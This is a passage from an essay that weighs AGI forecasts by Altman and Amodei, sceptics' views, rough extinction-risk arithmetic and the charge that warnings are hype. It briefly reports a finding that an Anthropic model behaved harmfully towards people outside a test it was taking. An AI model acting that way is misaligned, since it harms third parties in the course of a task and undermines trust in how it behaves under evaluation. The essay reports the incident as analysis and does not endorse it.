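Altman has changed the terms of his forecasts several times. He wrote in a January 2025 blog post that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", which Al-Sibai quotes in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*. Around the same time he told Bloomberg that AGI would arrive during Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029. He also admitted to changing the definition of AGI, according to Keegan (2025) in *Altman*.

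In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 post, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and said he generally meant a system that can handle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". That is an easier standard than matching people across nearly all intellectual tasks. A system could meet it and still be bad at learning an unfamiliar job.

By October 2025 Altman preferred a different target. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes his goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which he offered instead of a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. In June 2026 he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, made a more modest forecast in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wrote that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its own researchers. They did not say what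 fraction would count as significant, but an outsider could at least try to check the forecast in 2028.

Nobody could check Altman's remarks about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to control or understand. In July 2026 he said humanity was already in it. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman said on a podcast released on 6 December that humanity was "on the eve of" it.

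Amodei mostly avoids the term AGI. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wrote about "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. He said it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Barfield quoted only the date and presented it as a forecast of AGI. Because Amodei also allowed for a much later date, his forecast is nearly impossible to prove wrong. The models of December 2026 fit his description best in mathematics and less well in theoretical physics, where agents working alone have yet to make a notable breakthrough.

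Amodei's forecast about programming was easier to test. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in six months, and Where's Your Ed At's *The Hater's Guide to Anthropic* points out that this didn't happen. But in October 2026 Infobae reported, citing a securities filing by Anthropic, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that September. So the forecast came true a year late, at one of the companies best placed to fulfill it. People who dismissed it as hype in 2025 were right that it wouldn't happen on schedule, but they misjudged where programming was heading.

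Both men now want limits on what they are building. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, but that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. His main worry is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the postponement was mainly to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behavior matches what people intend), as quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman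 Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The limits would rise as confidence in safety measures grew. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh, but the strictness of the limits would depend on who judges that confidence.

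Altman continued his sales talk the same week. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. On the podcast a few days later, he said his confidence that full RSI would go well for people was "not super-high".

### What researchers outside the companies expected

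In March 2025 Barfield reported on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. More than three-quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Bupe had made a similar argument a year earlier, and the survey shows that such doubts about scaling were mainstream.

The result is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive than it seems. As Barfield describes it, the question concerned only one route to AGI, scaling, and the companies have since relied heavily on others, such as better training methods. The respondents could therefore be right about scaling even if AGI arrives soon. The survey also predates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the other results of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what they would say now.

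Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who also builds AI applications, wrote in *Don't Believe The Hype!* that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can is "decades away or longer". He explained that he would not trust a leading LLM by itself to prioritize his calendar or screen résumés. One of his teams built a decent résumé screener, but only after a lot of customization. He added that developers have few tools, all of them inefficient, for getting a system to learn from feedback as it repeats a particular task.

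This is a practical version of Bupe's distinction between solving anything and learning anything. It is harder to answer with a list of impressive results, because a model can prove a famous theorem and still fail to learn from a month of corrections in an office. The argument does not establish how long the weakness will last, and Ng's "decades" is a judgment that he does not derive from anything measurable.

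### From the limits of LLMs to the risk of extinction

Someone who accepts Bupe's view of LLMs might reason as follows:

1. LLMs only fit curves to data.
2. They will therefore not become AGI.
3. Forecasts of AGI within a few years are therefore wrong.
4. Warnings of human extinction are therefore wrong too.

Bupe has argued for the first claim but is not on record as making the last two.

AGI is a standard of performance, so curve fitting does not by itself rule it out. Ng's point about learning on the job is a better reason to think that LLMs will fall short. But even if no LLM ever becomes AGI, another kind of system might, and LLMs could speed up the research that leads to it. Altman and Pachocki expect that within a few years, AI that does AI research will determine the pace of progress. One can therefore agree with Bupe about LLMs and still expect AGI soon. The speed-up would be small,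 though, if researchers lack a good idea rather than the time to test the ideas they have.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much doubt about LLMs should reduce worry about extinction. Suppose a sceptic gives LLMs a 10% chance of becoming AGI within ten years and, if they don't, gives other methods a 5% chance. The total chance of AGI is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%

If AGI would carry a 10% risk of extinction, the sceptic should put the risk from AGI built in that decade at about 1.5%. Someone who accepts the same 10% but puts the chance of AGI at 80% gets 8%. Doubting LLMs lowers the estimate by a factor of more than five, but few people would accept a 1.5% risk of everyone dying.

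The 10% in that calculation depends on questions that Bupe's argument does not cover, such as what goals an AI would have and whether people could stop it. For the same reason, pessimists would not show that AGI will kill anyone just by showing that it is near.

A later date for AGI weakens some warnings. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reads two well-known 2025 publications, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as asserting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. If AGI is 40 years away, that claim is false, but AGI could still be dangerous whenever it came. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, told Barfield that people would put some time into planning if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030. But 40 years would leave time for research and make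 an immediate halt much harder to justify.

Some dangers don't require AGI. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio argues that an AI need not be completely general to become a major threat, and he lists hacking, persuasion and strategic reasoning among the skills that would make one dangerous. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had behaved harmfully towards people outside a test it was taking, though the institute said no actual harm resulted. Such behaviour is far less serious than extinction, and anyone who predicts that AI with narrower abilities will cause extinction still has to explain how.

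Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares Bupe's view that neural networks, as people usually use them, are function approximators, and said so in an interview with *Communications of the ACM*. But he also has concerns about AI, which he wrote about in his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, and he thinks the current path is wrong both technically and morally.

### The charge of hype

Some critics say that talk of AGI and extinction mainly serves AI companies. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that businesses have made big investments that have to pay off. He said companies claim their technology is so dangerous that only they can be trusted to operate it, which leaves the public dependent on them. An essay in *Noema*, excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, calls the prophecy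 of superintelligence "a strategy for power" that draws attention away from present harms.

The charge of hype can mean that companies gain from AGI forecasts and extinction warnings, that the people making them don't believe them, or that they are false. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Companies clearly gain from forecasts of AGI, which help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing. The gain from warnings is less obvious. CNN's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller* (2025) compares Amodei to the head of a soda company who announces that soda-making technology will ruin the global economy. People would think the soda executive was lying or detached from reality, yet they listen when Amodei says AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs. An employer could also take that warning as an advertisement for AI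 that can do those jobs.

Investors did not seem to mind Amodei's slowdown either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that caution is costing the company money.

But commercial interest doesn't push everyone in the same direction. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, told Fortune (2023) that "fantastical stories" about AI doom were distractions from real risks such as bad medical advice from chatbots. Sceptics can have commercial interests too. Ng complains that hype makes investors afraid to fund companies that build applications on top of AI models, and his own teams build applications.

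The evidence that the speakers are insincere is much weaker. In January 2025, Altman told fans to lower their expectations after rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). Someone who wanted only to inflate expectations could have kept quiet, although Altman may have wanted to avoid a letdown.

The best evidence that Amodei is insincere is the gap between his warnings and his actions. According to Parekh, he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks the danger is real, had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. After the November announcement, he raised the proposed speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing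 to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

Competition is another explanation for the gap. A company that stops alone may hand the lead to a competitor, and Amodei argues that not building AI would leave it to authoritarian governments. That argument is convenient for someone who sells AI, but a sincere person could believe it. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join AI companies. If so, company leaders could all be sincere and still be a biased sample of expert opinion.

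Whether the talk is false depends on the technology, and the speakers' motives can't settle that. Motives do affect how far a listener should trust them. Suppose the head of an AI company would announce that AGI is near 95% of the time if it were near, and 80% of the time if it were not. A listener who thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance should now think

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 34%

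The announcement provides almost no evidence, but it doesn't lower the listener's estimate below 30%. Someone who treats hype as a refutation would need to show that it does.

### Warnings from people with less to gain

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026. On 8 September he wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when the company was about to go public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about what the staff believe and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

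Coxon's warning is hard to explain as a sales pitch. It is good evidence that at least some people building AI mean what they say, but weaker evidence that they are right. Forlini complained that Coxon gave no proof or specific examples, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". Documents could have supported his claim that the companies are reckless, but would have helped less with the claim about extinction, which depends on how systems that nobody has built yet would behave.

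Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, went further on 8 October 2026. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged safety-minded staff to quit. He founded a nonprofit that works on safer AI, so he has a professional stake in the subject, but he doesn't profit when the companies sell more.

Hype can't fully explain the warnings, because some people outside the companies are more worried than the companies publicly say they are. Coxon, Bengio and Häggström are among them, and they want the companies to do much more. Their agreement shouldn't count as three independent findings, since they are reasoning from much the same arguments and evidence. Other outsiders are calmer, as one would expect if the warnings were hype. Kersting says he can understand the fears but thinks computers will take a long time to match human intelligence, if they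 ever do.
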